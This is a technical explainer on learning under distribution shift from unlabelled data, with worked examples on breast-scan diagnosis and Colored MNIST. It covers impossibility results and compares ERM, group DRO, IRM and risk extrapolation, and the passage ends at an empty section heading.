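# Unsupervised out-of-distribution generalisation: what unlabelled data can teach an algorithm about distribution shift

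## The task: predicting after a shift when labels are missing

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the area of machine learning that deals with models that must predict on data unlike their training data. Standard theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. In practice this assumption often fails, and it tends to fail where nobody has yet produced labels, the correct answers from which a model learns. Unsupervised out-of-distribution generalisation is the attempt to use unlabelled data to prepare for changes in distribution or adjust to them.

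Suppose one hospital has trained a model to estimate from breast X-rays whether a mass is malignant, using scans labelled with diagnoses. A second hospital wants to use the model and has thousands of archived scans, but no diagnoses linked to them. The model may perform worse there. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* compared models on cases from Duke University, Emory University and the software company iCAD, and reported that all of them lost performance when the institution changed. Emory's patients tended to be younger than Duke's, and iCAD's tended to be older. The share of malignant cases differed even more: 36 of 78 in the Duke test set (46%), 27 of 103 at Emory (26%) and 447 of 449 at iCAD (over 99%).

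Here x is the scan and y is the diagnosis, with y = 1 for malignant and y = 0 for benign. A hospital's distribution, P(x, y), gives the probability of every combination of scan and diagnosis there. An environment, which many authors call a "domain", is any setting whose data come from a single distribution, such as a hospital, a month or a camera. The source is the environment, or group of environments, that supplies labelled training data, and the target is the environment where predictions are needed. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on.

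To measure how well a predictor f does, one picks a loss ℓ, a number for how bad each prediction is given the truth. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of f in environment e is its expected loss there, which Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, writes as

R^e(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) coming from the distribution of e.

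With the 0-or-1 loss this is just the error rate. Measuring it directly takes labels from e, and the second hospital has none.

### How a distribution can shift

Any joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y).

The left-hand split combines how common a scan is with how likely malignancy is given that scan. The right-hand split combines how common malignancy is with what malignant and benign masses look like. The standard names for shifts depend on which factor changes and which stays the same.

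In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. For example, the new hospital scans more women with dense breasts, but the probability of malignancy for a given scan is the same as before. In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not, as when malignant masses are rarer at the new hospital but look the same. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, as when pathologists change the criteria for malignancy and the same scan now gets a different diagnosis.

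These categories can overlap, for example when a scan is reduced to one feature, whether the mass has a spiky outline. At the source, half of all masses are malignant, and 80% of malignant masses and 20% of benign ones are spiky. Among 100 masses, 40 are spiky and malignant and 10 are spiky and benign, so a spiky mass is malignant with probability 40/50, or 80%. At a screening clinic, only 20 masses in 100 are malignant, but the same percentage of each class is spiky. There, 16 malignant masses and 16 benign ones are spiky, so a spiky mass is malignant with probability 50%. Pure label shift has therefore changed P(y | x).

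*Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) sorts shifts only into covariate and concept shift, so the screening clinic would fall under concept shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) lists label shift separately. The separate category is useful here because it specifies that P(x | y) stayed the same, which an algorithm can use. Zhao also warns that the names are "diagnostic language, not guarantees", so calling a shift a covariate shift does not make P(y | x) stable.

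### Which way the arrow points

Prediction runs from the input x to the label y, but causation may run in either direction. A prediction is called causal if x causes y and anti-causal if y causes x. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives handwritten digits as an anti-causal example. A person's intention to write a 7 causes the hand movement that produces the image, and a classifier must recover the 7 from that image. The paper's causal example is predicting splicing, the cutting and rejoining of genetic transcripts in a cell, from the genomic sequence that the splicing machinery works on. Detecting a tumour from a scan is also anti-causal, because the tumour affects what the scan shows.

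The direction matters because Schölkopf and colleagues assume throughout that the mechanism turning cause into effect contains no information about how the causes are distributed, and that a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. Under this assumption, a change in the distribution of the causes produces covariate shift when the prediction is causal and label shift when it is anti-causal. The assumption also affects whether unlabelled inputs can help at all. Schölkopf and colleagues add that the learned rule may need adjusting even under covariate shift, because a model fitted to finite data tends to be accurate where source inputs were plentiful but may not be accurate where the target inputs are.

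An environment can also act on the input directly. *Anti-causal domain generalization* (Saengkyongam, Gamella and colleagues, 2026) studies the diagram y → x ← e, where the environment e adds a disturbance to x that is independent of y. Suppose benign masses have an average brightness of 100 and malignant ones 120, and the model puts its cut-off at 110. A new scanner adds 15 to every measurement, so the average benign mass now measures 115 and the model flags it. The patients are the same, so P(y) is unchanged, but P(x), P(x | y) and P(y | x) have all changed. By the definitions above this is concept shift, but the scanner changes every measurement by the same amount, and an algorithm might learn that regularity from scans alone.

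### Three meanings of "unsupervised"

Researchers use the word for at least three situations, and results from one do not carry over to another without argument.

The oldest setting is unsupervised domain adaptation, where the algorithm has labelled data from the source and unlabelled inputs from the target. It can observe P(x, y) at the first hospital and P(x) at the second, so it can measure how the two sets of scans differ. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) treats a harder version with several labelled environments, where the process that generates the label also varies between environments. It recovers the target's P(y | x) by assuming that it decomposes into a part that does not depend on the environment and a part that does not depend on the label.

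Saengkyongam and colleagues study a setting with labels from a few environments, unlabelled data from many, and no data from the target. For example, two hospitals might provide scans with diagnoses and forty more provide scans only, while a forty-third provides nothing until the day the model goes into use. An algorithm can observe how scans vary across the first forty-two hospitals, but not where in that variation the last one will fall. This is a form of domain generalisation, which means training on several environments in order to predict in an unseen one. Its usual methods need more labels. As *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data* (2026) points out, methods that look for relations shared by all environments typically assume labels in every one. *Unlocking the Potential of Unlabeled Data in Semi-Supervised Domain Generalization* (2025) formally defines a related setting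 in which each source environment has a small labelled portion and a large unlabelled one, so every hospital would contribute some evidence about P(y | x).

Finally, there may be no labels at all during learning. In *On Challenges in Unsupervised Domain Generalization*, Narayanan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2022) train a model on unlabelled images from several domains and test whether it groups images from an unseen domain by what they depict. Liu and colleagues describe the same setting as a way to initialise a model that someone later gives a task and labels. The algorithm can observe only P(x) in each source environment. It has no y, and no information about which y will be needed later. The same scans could be used to find tumours, estimate age or identify the scanner, so a feature that is a nuisance for one task may be the target of another.

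### Shift models

The algorithm always needs a shift model, which is a description of which distributions can occur and how one changes into another. A shift model can come from assumptions or from data, and shift models vary in how much they specify about the possible shifts.

The least detailed shift model is a set of possible environments. For the hospitals, the set might contain every environment where the malignant share is between 10% and 60% and where malignant and benign masses look as they do at the source. The iCAD data, at over 99% malignant, would fall outside it. The set does not rank its members, so a malignant share of 12% is considered neither more nor less likely than one of 30%. Zhao observes that a set that is too large includes environments with arbitrary labels, where no predictor can do well, while one that is too small may leave out the shift that actually happens.

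A probability distribution over environments also specifies how often each one occurs. For example, two thirds of hospitals might have a malignant share between 20% and 40%. The simulations in *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes* (2026) draw the training environments and 50 new test environments from one population, although P(y | x) differs between environments. Liu and colleagues note that federated learning, in which many separate data holders train a model jointly, often makes the same assumption about its participants. Arjovsky doubts how widely this approach applies. He argues that people may know some environments are likelier than others without being able to write that knowledge down as a probability distribution, and that even a correct distribution often leads to integrals nobody can compute.

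A still more ambitious option is to assume a law by which each distribution follows from the last. If the malignant share at one hospital is 20%, 24% and 28% over three months, the law "add four points a month" gives 32% for the next. A law can also include chance, and then it gives a spread of possible next distributions instead of one. A law is a stronger assumption than a set, so there is more to get wrong. If the share stops rising at 28%, this law fails, but the set from 10% to 60% still includes the true share.

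### What counts as success

The measure of success depends on the kind of shift model. With a set E of environments, the goal can be a low worst-case risk, the maximum of R^e(f) over all e in E. Arjovsky mostly uses this criterion, and Saengkyongam and colleagues adopt it. With a probability distribution P(e), the goal can be a low average risk, ∫ R^e(f) P(e) de. With a law, the goal can be a low risk in the next time step, R^(t+1)(f).

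All three have drawbacks. One hospital with blurred scans can determine the worst-case risk, and two predictors that perform equally there then count as equal even if one is clearly worse everywhere else. The average risk can be low even if the model is useless at one hospital. The estimated risk in the next step is only as accurate as the law used to predict that step.

The choice changes which predictor is best, and an example of Arjovsky's makes this easy to check. Let

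x₁ = noise, y = x₁ + noise, x₂ = βy + noise,

where the three noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. So x₁ is a cause of y, x₂ is an effect of it, and β is the one number that varies between environments. The training environments have β = 10 and β = 20, and β may be any number at the target, −200 for instance. A linear predictor ax₁ + bx₂ then has expected squared error

(1 − a − bβ)² + (1 − bβ)² + b².

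Suppose we extend the example with a proposed law that β rises by 10 at every step, so the next value is 30. Minimising the formula under each of the three criteria then gives a different predictor.

| Criterion | Best predictor | Average risk at β = 10 and 20 | Risk at β = 30 | Risk at β = −200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over β = 10 and 20 | (17x₁ + 5x₂)/92 | 0.18 | 1.06 | 277 |
| Worst case over all β | x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
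| Next step, β = 30 | (x₁ + 30x₂)/901 | 0.56 | 0.001 | 117 |

Relying on x₁ alone gives more than five times the training risk of the top row, but it is the only choice with a finite worst case, since any weight on x₂ produces unlimited error as β grows. The worst case depends on which values β can take. If β could only ever be 10 or 20, the top predictor's worst risk would be 0.29, and discarding x₂ would be a mistake. Arjovsky similarly accepts that minimising the average training error is essentially the best one can do for average target error if the target environments come from the same population as the training ones and nothing else is known.

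### The open question

An answerable form of the question is which shift models an algorithm can learn from P(x) alone, and when knowing one improves predictions of y. A method can succeed at one part and fail at the other. Arjovsky calls the general problem unsolvable without assumptions, so any answer will depend on the assumptions made.

His example shows both outcomes. The average of x₁x₂ in any environment equals β, so an algorithm that already has the three equations can compute β from the target's unlabelled inputs and switch to the best predictor for that environment, (x₁ + βx₂)/(1 + β²). Its risk is 1/(1 + β²), which at β = −200 is 0.000025, against 1 for the cautious predictor. Suppose instead that β is fixed and the mean of x₁ varies (Arjovsky varies both in a later refinement). The algorithm can estimate the new mean from unlabelled inputs just as easily, but the best predictor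 does not depend on it, so even learning this shift perfectly does not improve predictions.

The gain in the first case depends on having the equations beforehand. Without them, an algorithm could still compute the average of x₁x₂ but would have no way to relate it to y.

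## What unlabelled data cannot settle

Even with unlimited labelled source data and unlimited unlabelled target inputs, an algorithm may have no way to learn the target's labels. The standard argument is that two worlds can produce the same data and differ only in the target labels, which nobody has collected.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose radiologists at a source hospital record whether each breast mass is bright or dark on the scan and whether its outline is spiky or smooth. Every malignant mass there is bright and spiky, and every benign one is dark and smooth. Of 100 unlabelled masses at the target hospital, 60 are dark and spiky and 40 are bright and smooth.

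In the outline world, spiky masses are malignant at both hospitals, so the target has 60 malignant masses and 40 benign ones. In the brightness world, bright masses are malignant at both hospitals, so the target has 40 malignant masses and 60 benign ones. Both worlds fit the source data perfectly and contain the same target scans, but every target mass has opposite diagnoses in the two worlds.

An algorithm receives the same data in both worlds, so it makes the same predictions in both. Its prediction for any given mass is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its errors in the two worlds add up to 100.

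| Prediction rule | Errors in the outline world | Errors in the brightness world |
|---|---|---|
| Spiky means malignant | 0 | 100 |
| Bright means malignant | 100 | 0 |
| Every mass is malignant | 40 | 60 |
| Toss a coin for each mass | 50 on average | 50 on average |

So the error rate averages 50% over the two worlds and is at least 50% in one or both of them. Randomising does not help, because an algorithm that calls a mass malignant with probability p is wrong with probability p in one world and 1 − p in the other. More scans do not help either, because the algorithm would receive the same scans in both worlds. With three or more possible labels, the average can exceed 50%, since a prediction may be wrong in both worlds.

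By the same reasoning, if the two worlds disagree on only a fraction q of the target inputs, the average error is at least q/2. An assumption under which the worlds agree on 80% of scans therefore reduces the lower bound on the average error from 50% to 10%.

A little label information would settle the matter. One biopsy of a dark, spiky mass would show which world this is. A cancer registry's report that 60% of the target's masses are malignant would also show this, even without a diagnosis for any particular scan.

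### When source labels, target inputs or target labels decide

Sometimes the data can be used to tell two such worlds apart, and *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows when. The learner has a list of candidate feature maps, which are functions that reduce an input to the part that might matter for the label. At least one of these maps is known to work for both source and target, but it is not known which one.

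They illustrate the problem with three scatter plots and two candidate maps, one that keeps only the horizontal coordinate and one that keeps only the vertical. A few made-up points reproduce the logic of each plot, with brightness as the horizontal coordinate and spikiness as the vertical. Each pair below lists them in that order.

| Labelled source masses | Unlabelled target masses | What identifies the right map |
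|---|---|---|
| Benign (0, 0) and (1, 0); malignant (0, 1) and (1, 1) | (5, 0) and (5, 1) | Source data alone |
| Benign (0, 0); malignant (1, 1) | (5, 0) and (5, 1) | Source data with target inputs |
| Benign (0, 0); malignant (1, 1) | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | Target labels only |

In the top row, a map that keeps only brightness puts one benign and one malignant mass at 0 and another such pair at 1. No classifier can then separate benign from malignant, so the learner can rule out brightness and choose spikiness before it sees any target scans.

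In the middle row, both maps separate the source classes perfectly, so the learner cannot choose between them from source data alone. The target scans have a brightness of 5, far from any source value, but their spikiness scores of 0 and 1 match source values exactly. If we assume that the right map must bring target inputs close to source inputs, the learner can discard brightness. In the bottom row, both maps separate the source classes and place every target mass exactly on a source value, but they imply opposite diagnoses, as in the outline world and the brightness world.

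Bhattacharjee and colleagues turn these observations into three conditions on a feature map:

- It is source-preserving if the best classifier on the reduced source data is as accurate as the best one on the full data, and a gap still separates the classes.
- It is contracting if every target input lands near some source input, where "near" means within a fixed fraction, smaller than half, of the gap between the classes.
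- It is Bayes-unifying if, whenever a source input and a target input land within half that gap of each other, the best label is the same for both.

A learner can check the source-preserving condition with labelled source data and the contracting condition with unlabelled target inputs, but it needs target labels to check whether a map is Bayes-unifying. The paper's main assumption, that at least one candidate map meets all three conditions, adapts the idea behind invariant risk minimisation, a method for learning from several labelled environments. Given such a map, a learner that classifies each target input by its nearest source neighbours approaches the best possible target accuracy as the source sample grows.

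The difficulty is finding the map. With source data alone, a guarantee is possible if every source-preserving candidate also meets the other two conditions. If some candidate does not, any learner that succeeds on the original problem fails on some other problem with a nearly identical source and a corresponding target. A good map still exists in that second problem, but for arbitrarily large samples the learner has at least a one-in-four chance of an error rate more than 25 percentage points above the best possible.

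Unlabelled target inputs weaken the requirement, so that only candidates that are both source-preserving and contracting must be Bayes-unifying. This condition is also sufficient and necessary. To prove that it is necessary, Bhattacharjee and colleagues keep the source data and target inputs fixed and change only the target labels, so their proof is a general form of the two-worlds argument.

When only labels can decide between the candidate maps, the learner may not need many of them. It can train a nearest-neighbour classifier on source data under each map and use the labelled target cases only to pick the map whose classifier makes the fewest errors on them. The number of target labels needed depends mainly on how rich the set of candidate maps is. For maps that select K of D measurements, the bound on richness is K log D, so for a fixed K it only doubles when D rises from a thousand to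 a million.

### Why covariate shift is not enough

Most work on domain adaptation makes assumptions about distributions instead of feature maps, and the most common is covariate shift. This assumption does not rule out either of the two worlds, because the source hospital has no dark, spiky masses and no bright, smooth ones. No diagnosis of such a mass at the target hospital can therefore contradict the source's P(y | x).

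Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that the covariate shift assumption remains too weak even with either of two further assumptions. Both involve the hypothesis class, the set of predictors the algorithm chooses from.

One assumption is that the source and target inputs have similar distributions. Ben-David and colleagues measure this by considering every region of inputs on which some two predictors in the class disagree. They find the region where the fraction of source inputs differs most from the fraction of target inputs, and double that difference. The other assumption is that there is a good joint hypothesis, a single predictor in the class whose source and target error rates have a small sum.

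Their construction for similar inputs is easy to reproduce with whole numbers. Let the source inputs be the odd numbers from 1 to 199, all equally likely and labelled 0, and let the target inputs be the even numbers from 0 to 198. The hypothesis class contains threshold rules, which predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 from there on. Any two threshold rules disagree on an interval of whole numbers, in which the counts of odd and even numbers differ by at most one. Since there are 100 numbers of each kind, the shares of source and target inputs in that interval differ by at most one percentage point. The distance is therefore at most 0.02, so the two sets of inputs are almost the same by this measure.

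Let all the even numbers have label 1 in one world and label 0 in the other. No number occurs in both source and target, so covariate shift holds in both worlds. The algorithm receives the same labelled odd numbers and unlabelled even numbers in each world, so its two error rates again sum to 1. Spacing the points more finely can make the distance between source and target arbitrarily small without changing this result. Covariate shift and similar inputs together therefore don't guarantee a low target error.

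Assuming a good joint hypothesis would have excluded the world in which the even numbers are all 1s and the odd numbers all 0s, because the source and target error rates of any threshold rule there sum to at least 0.99. But covariate shift and a good joint hypothesis are not enough together, as Ben-David and colleagues show with an example in which the whole target lies in a corner of the source.

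Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1. In the source, the label is 1 up to 0.85, 0 from 0.85 to 0.95, and 1 again above 0.95. These ranges contain 85%, 10% and 5% of the source cases. All target inputs lie above 0.95, on points interleaved with the source's, as the odd and even numbers were. If the target labels are all 1, always predicting 1 gives 10% error on the source and none on the target. If they are all 0, predicting 1 up to 0.85 and 0 above it gives 5% error on the source and none on the target. A good joint hypothesis exists in both cases, but the algorithm cannot tell which case it is in.

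The same example shows that reweighting can help or hurt. This common technique gives more weight to source examples in regions where target inputs are frequent. Ordinary training picks 0.85, the cut-off with the lowest source error, so it predicts 0 for the whole target. Reweighted training gives most weight to the last stretch, where the source labels are 1, so it predicts 1 for the whole target. Whichever labels the target has, one method predicts all of them correctly and the other predicts none correctly.

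Similar inputs and a good joint hypothesis are together sufficient, so also assuming covariate shift is redundant. An earlier result that Ben-David and colleagues cite states that, for any predictor in the class, the source and target error rates differ by at most the distance between the source and target inputs plus the error of the best joint hypothesis. Only the distance can be estimated without target labels, because the joint error depends on those labels. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates the published error bounds and marks most of them as containing a term that, like the joint error, cannot be estimated from the available data.

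Real hospitals share many kinds of scan, while these examples keep source and target inputs apart. With unlimited data, overlap and covariate shift together would determine the target labels. But Ben-David and colleagues argue that giving every input missing from the source a tiny probability there would not change the outcome. If one source mass in a million is dark and spiky, unlimited data would settle the diagnosis of such masses, but a hospital with a thousand scans will almost certainly have none.

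### Estimating accuracy is as hard as predicting

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that estimating a model's accuracy at the target is in general no easier than finding a good predictor, even though accuracy is a single number. Even with complete knowledge of the source distribution and of the target inputs, an estimator can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if this knowledge, together with the assumptions about the shift, leaves exactly one possible P(y | x) at the target.

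Suppose two versions of P(y | x) remain possible, A and B. Take the classifier that predicts "malignant" wherever A makes malignancy more probable than B does, and "benign" everywhere else. This classifier is more accurate if A is true than if B is true, so the data do not determine its accuracy.

Garg and colleagues use two overlapping bell curves to show that assuming covariate shift and assuming label shift can lead to different answers from the same data. The earlier screening clinic example shows this with simpler arithmetic. Suppose we know the source distribution in full but know only that 32% of the clinic's masses are spiky. We want to assess a classifier that labels every mass benign.

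Under label shift, only a malignant share of 20% produces that figure, so the classifier's error rate is 20%. Under covariate shift, 80% of spiky masses and 20% of smooth ones are malignant, as in the source data. The malignant share is then 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.392, so the error rate is 39.2%. The unlabelled data give no reason to prefer either error rate.

Some classifiers avoid this problem. The rule "spiky means malignant" has a 20% error rate under both assumptions, so its accuracy can be estimated without knowing which one holds. But no estimator can work for every classifier and every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues accept that this limit also applies to their estimator, which uses the model's confidence and does well on many benchmarks.

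### How much the worst case matters

These are worst-case results. Ben-David and colleagues prove that every algorithm fails on some labelling, but not how often such labellings occur in practice. They also note that adaptation clearly works in animals, humans and machine learning. A radiologist would probably think the brightness world unlikely, because brightness depends partly on the scanner. Someone who is 90% confident in the outline world and predicts from outlines expects an error rate of 10%, not 50%.

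That is a fair reply, but the 90% comes from medical knowledge, and the scans from these two hospitals contain no evidence for it. Unlabelled scans from forty more hospitals might show that brightness varies from scanner to scanner while outlines do not. To make a diagnosis from that, an algorithm would still have to assume that the steadier feature is the one related to malignancy.

Real shifts also have structure that distance measures can miss. Bhattacharjee and colleagues started by observing that many large models do well on data quite unlike their training data, where the usual bounds give only weak guarantees. In the second of their three cases, source and target do not overlap, yet unlabelled target inputs are enough. But this holds only if the learner's list contains a map that meets all three conditions, so the structure is assumed here too.

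Unlabelled data can also reduce the number of labels needed if the assumptions are strong enough. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner assume covariate shift and other strong conditions, including that some predictor in a small class makes no errors on the target. The total amount of data required still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, nearly all of that data can be unlabelled target inputs, with about as many source labels as ordinary learning requires. This makes a large practical difference when scans cost much less than diagnoses.

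Another response is to accept that several worlds remain possible and to narrow the set. This is partial identification: the data and assumptions rule out some answers without singling one out. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, apply it to the target's P(y | x). They suppose that a hidden variable u influences both the input and the label, and that the probability of the label given x and u is the same in every environment. The distribution of u given x may change. In any environment,

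P(y | x) = Σ P(u | x) P(y | x, u), summed over the values of u.

Their example is a panel that answers moral questions, where u stands for a respondent's values. Take the question of whether a scientist should test a drug on a volunteer who may suffer permanent mental impairment. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of people who judge acts by their outcomes would approve, while 20% of people who hold to fixed rules would. A panel split equally between the two groups gives 55% approval. A new panel with an unknown mix of the same groups must then give between 20% and 90% approval, a wide range that still rules out many possibilities.

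We cannot work out the 90% and the 20% from the source data, though, because approval rates of 80% and 30% would also give 55% in an equally split panel. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim therefore further assume that a pretrained network has turned each input into a list of numbers, and that simple functions of those numbers give both factors in the sum. In their algorithm, an adversary searches for a target distribution that fits the source data and these assumptions but gives the current predictor a high loss, and a learner revises the predictor to do as well as possible against the worst distribution found so far. They prove that, with unlimited source data and perfect optimisation, the algorithm achieves the lowest possible worst-case loss over all the targets that their assumptions allow.

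Jalaldoust and Bareinboim test the method on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is associated with the label in the two source environments and with the opposite label in the target. It reaches 76% accuracy, while 14 earlier methods reach about 10%, worse than guessing, because they still rely on colour. The data set is artificial and was designed around this kind of reversal, and on two benchmarks of real images they claim only competitive results. The method also learns from several labelled sources and uses no target inputs, so the results show how assumptions can narrow the possible worlds but do not measure what unlabelled target data would add. The assumptions cannot be fully tested either. One requires the target inputs to match source inputs after a particular transformation, and they state that source data cannot confirm this.

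A useful check for any method that learns from unlabelled data under shift is to ask which assumption rules out different target labels when everything the algorithm observes stays the same. If there is no such assumption, the method's success on a benchmark depends on some unidentified property of that benchmark, and we can't tell whether data from the next hospital will share it.

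## What labels from several environments add

With labels from two or more environments, an algorithm can measure how a feature relates to the label in each one and compare the results. If the relation differs between environments, the feature is unstable. A feature whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment may be stable, though that relation could still change in a new environment. Supervised domain generalisation depends on this comparison, and a small artificial data set shows what an algorithm loses without it.

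### Coloured digits with labels

Arjovsky describes how he and his colleagues built Colored MNIST, the set of digits on which Jalaldoust and Bareinboim tested their method. They gave the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so shape predicts the final label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. They also coloured each digit red or green. Predicting label 1 for red digits and label 0 for green ones is correct for 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other, but for only 10% in the test environment.

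An algorithm with labels can count how often each feature predicts the label correctly. Shape is right 75% of the time in both training environments, while colour drops from 90% in one to 80% in the other. With 400 labelled images from each environment, the standard error of that 10-point gap is 2.5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. This is good reason not to rely on colour, even before any data from the test environment is available.

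### The same digits without labels

Now suppose the algorithm can read shape and colour from each image but has no labels. It can still count how often the two agree, meaning that both point to the same label. Assume that the two labels are equally common and that shape and colour are independent given the label. If shape is right with probability s and colour with probability c, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

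P(agree) = sc + (1 − s)(1 − c).

| Environment | Shape right | Colour right | Shape and colour agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, more reliable colour | 75% | 90% | 0.675 + 0.025 = 70% |
| Training, less reliable colour | 75% | 80% | 0.600 + 0.050 = 65% |
| Test | 75% | 10% | 0.075 + 0.225 = 30% |

Without labels, only the last column is observable. The fall from 70% to 65% shows that something changed, but colour could have stayed at 90% while shape fell from 75% to 68.75%, since 0.6875 × 0.9 + 0.3125 × 0.1 is also 0.65. Under both explanations, half the images are red and half have the shape of a high digit. The two features therefore have the same joint distribution under both, and no number of unlabelled images could distinguish the explanations using these features alone.

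Rearranging the formula shows how general the problem is:

2P(agree) − 1 = (2s − 1)(2c − 1).

Unlabelled images are enough to calculate the product on the right, but not its two factors. Between the training environments the product falls from 0.4 to 0.3, which could be due to a change in either factor or both. In the test environment it is −0.4, so one factor has changed sign. If colour has reversed, the best rule is to predict the opposite of what colour indicates. If shape has reversed instead, so that it is right only 25% of the time, the best rule is to follow colour. The two rules give opposite predictions for every test image, as the outline world and the brightness world did for every mass.

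Labels from the first training environment alone would not settle this, because they would establish the starting values of 75% and 90% but not which of them fell. A hundred labels from the other training environment would usually be enough, because colour would match about 80 of them under one explanation and about 90 under the other, with a standard deviation of three or four. An assumption that shape is stable would also be enough, and would let the algorithm work out colour's reliability at test time from the 30%. A third feature that is independent of the other two given the label would work too.

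### How training methods use the labels

The simplest supervised method ignores the differences between environments. Pooled empirical risk minimisation merges the training data and minimises the average loss, which for environments of equal size means minimising

Σ R^e(f), summed over the training environments e.

Pooling assumes that the target resembles the merged data, or at least comes from the same population of environments. On the digits, predicting from colour gives an error rate of 10% in one training environment and 20% in the other, an average of 15%, compared with 25% for predicting from shape. A network trained on the pooled data therefore learns to rely on colour. Arjovsky's was 87.4% accurate in training and 17.1% at test. A network trained on grey versions of the same images reached 73.0% at test.

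Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss in the worst group instead:

max R^e(f), taken over the training groups e.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that this is the same as preparing for every possible mixture of the groups. If the groups are the two training environments, colour predicts the label correctly 80% to 90% of the time in any mixture. Its worst error rate is 20%, below the 25% for shape, so group DRO also chooses colour. Arjovsky proves that, under mild technical conditions, the solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, with non-negative weights. Worst-case training of this kind therefore interpolates between the training environments, and the test environment lies far outside their range.

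The result depends on the choice of groups. Sagawa and colleagues form one group for each combination of a label and a suspect attribute, which for the digits would give red 1s, green 1s, red 0s and green 0s. A classifier that uses colour gets every green 1 and every red 0 wrong, so its worst-group error is 100%, compared with 25% for one that uses shape. With these groups, group DRO selects the shape classifier, and the test environment is one of the possible mixtures of the groups. However, defining the groups this way requires someone to suspect colour beforehand.

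Even with the right groups, group DRO may do no better than pooling if the network is large enough to fit every training example perfectly. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so the same network minimises almost exactly both the average loss and the worst-group loss. Sagawa and colleagues saw this when they trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up only 1,387 of 162,770 training examples. With standard settings, both methods had 41.1% test accuracy on the worst group. A much stronger penalty on large weights stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. Worst-group accuracy then rose to 86.7% with group DRO and fell to 37.8% with pooling.

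Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, looks for the stable relation directly. It splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which predicts from those features. The aim is to minimise

Σ R^e(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best classifier on top of Φ in every training environment.

Under IRM's shift model, some representation has the same relation to the label in every environment, including the target, while everything else may change without limit. IRM works only if the loss rewards accurate probabilities. If the loss is the error rate, following colour is the best way to use it in both training environments, so the constraint would not exclude it. With squared error or cross-entropy (a loss that penalises confident mistakes heavily), the best colour-based classifier gives colour a 90% probability of being right in one environment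 and 80% in the other. No single colour-based classifier is optimal in both, so the constraint rules colour out.

Solving that problem exactly is hard, so Arjovsky replaces the constraint with a penalty. The practical version multiplies the whole predictor by a number w and checks whether moving w away from 1 would reduce the loss in any environment:

Σ [ R^e(f) + λ (slope of R^e(wf) at w = 1)² ].

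The penalty is easy to calculate if each label, shape and colour is written as +1 or −1 and the loss is squared error. The product of label and colour averages 0.8 in one training environment and 0.6 in the other, so the best predictor from colour alone on the pooled data is 0.7 × colour. Its slope is 2 × 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.8) = −0.14 in the first environment and +0.14 in the second, so its penalty is positive. The predictor 0.5 × shape has a slope of zero in both. It and the predictor that always outputs zero are the only weighted sums of shape and colour with zero penalty. Arjovsky's IRM network reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% at test, fairly close to the 75% that a perfect shape classifier would achieve.

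Risk extrapolation, or REx, compares the predictor's performance across environments instead of comparing the best classifiers. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, assume that the target will differ from the training environments in the same ways as they differ from each other, but possibly by much more. One version extends group DRO by allowing negative weights, as long as the weights sum to 1. With a weight of 2 on the environment where colour is 80% reliable and −1 on the one where it is 90% reliable, the weighted error rate of following colour is 2 × 20% − 10% = 30%. Following shape gives only 25%, so the method favours shape.

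For the digits, these weights correspond to a possible environment in which colour is 70% reliable. Weights of 8 and −7 give 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%, which is colour's reliability in the test environment. But weights of 10 and −9 would make colour reliable −10% of the time. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation can produce negative probabilities, so the method may optimise for environments that cannot exist.

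A simpler version penalises the variance of the risks. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) writes its objective as

Σ R^e(f) + λ Var(R^1(f), …, R^m(f)),

where m is the number of training environments. If we use error rates as the risks, colour scores 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.0025λ and shape scores 0.25 + 0.25, so shape wins once λ is above 80. The method deliberately accepts a higher training error in return for equal errors across environments.

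Equal errors are not always desirable. Suppose y = x₁ + noise, as in the earlier example, but the noise has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in another. The predictor x₁ is stable, but REx penalises it because its risks are 1 and 4. IRM does not, because no rescaling of x₁ would improve it in either environment. REx can be more useful under covariate shift. The full input then already satisfies IRM's constraint, so IRM removes nothing, but REx can still push a model of limited size to reduce its error on the kinds of input it handles badly.

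### How many environments IRM needs

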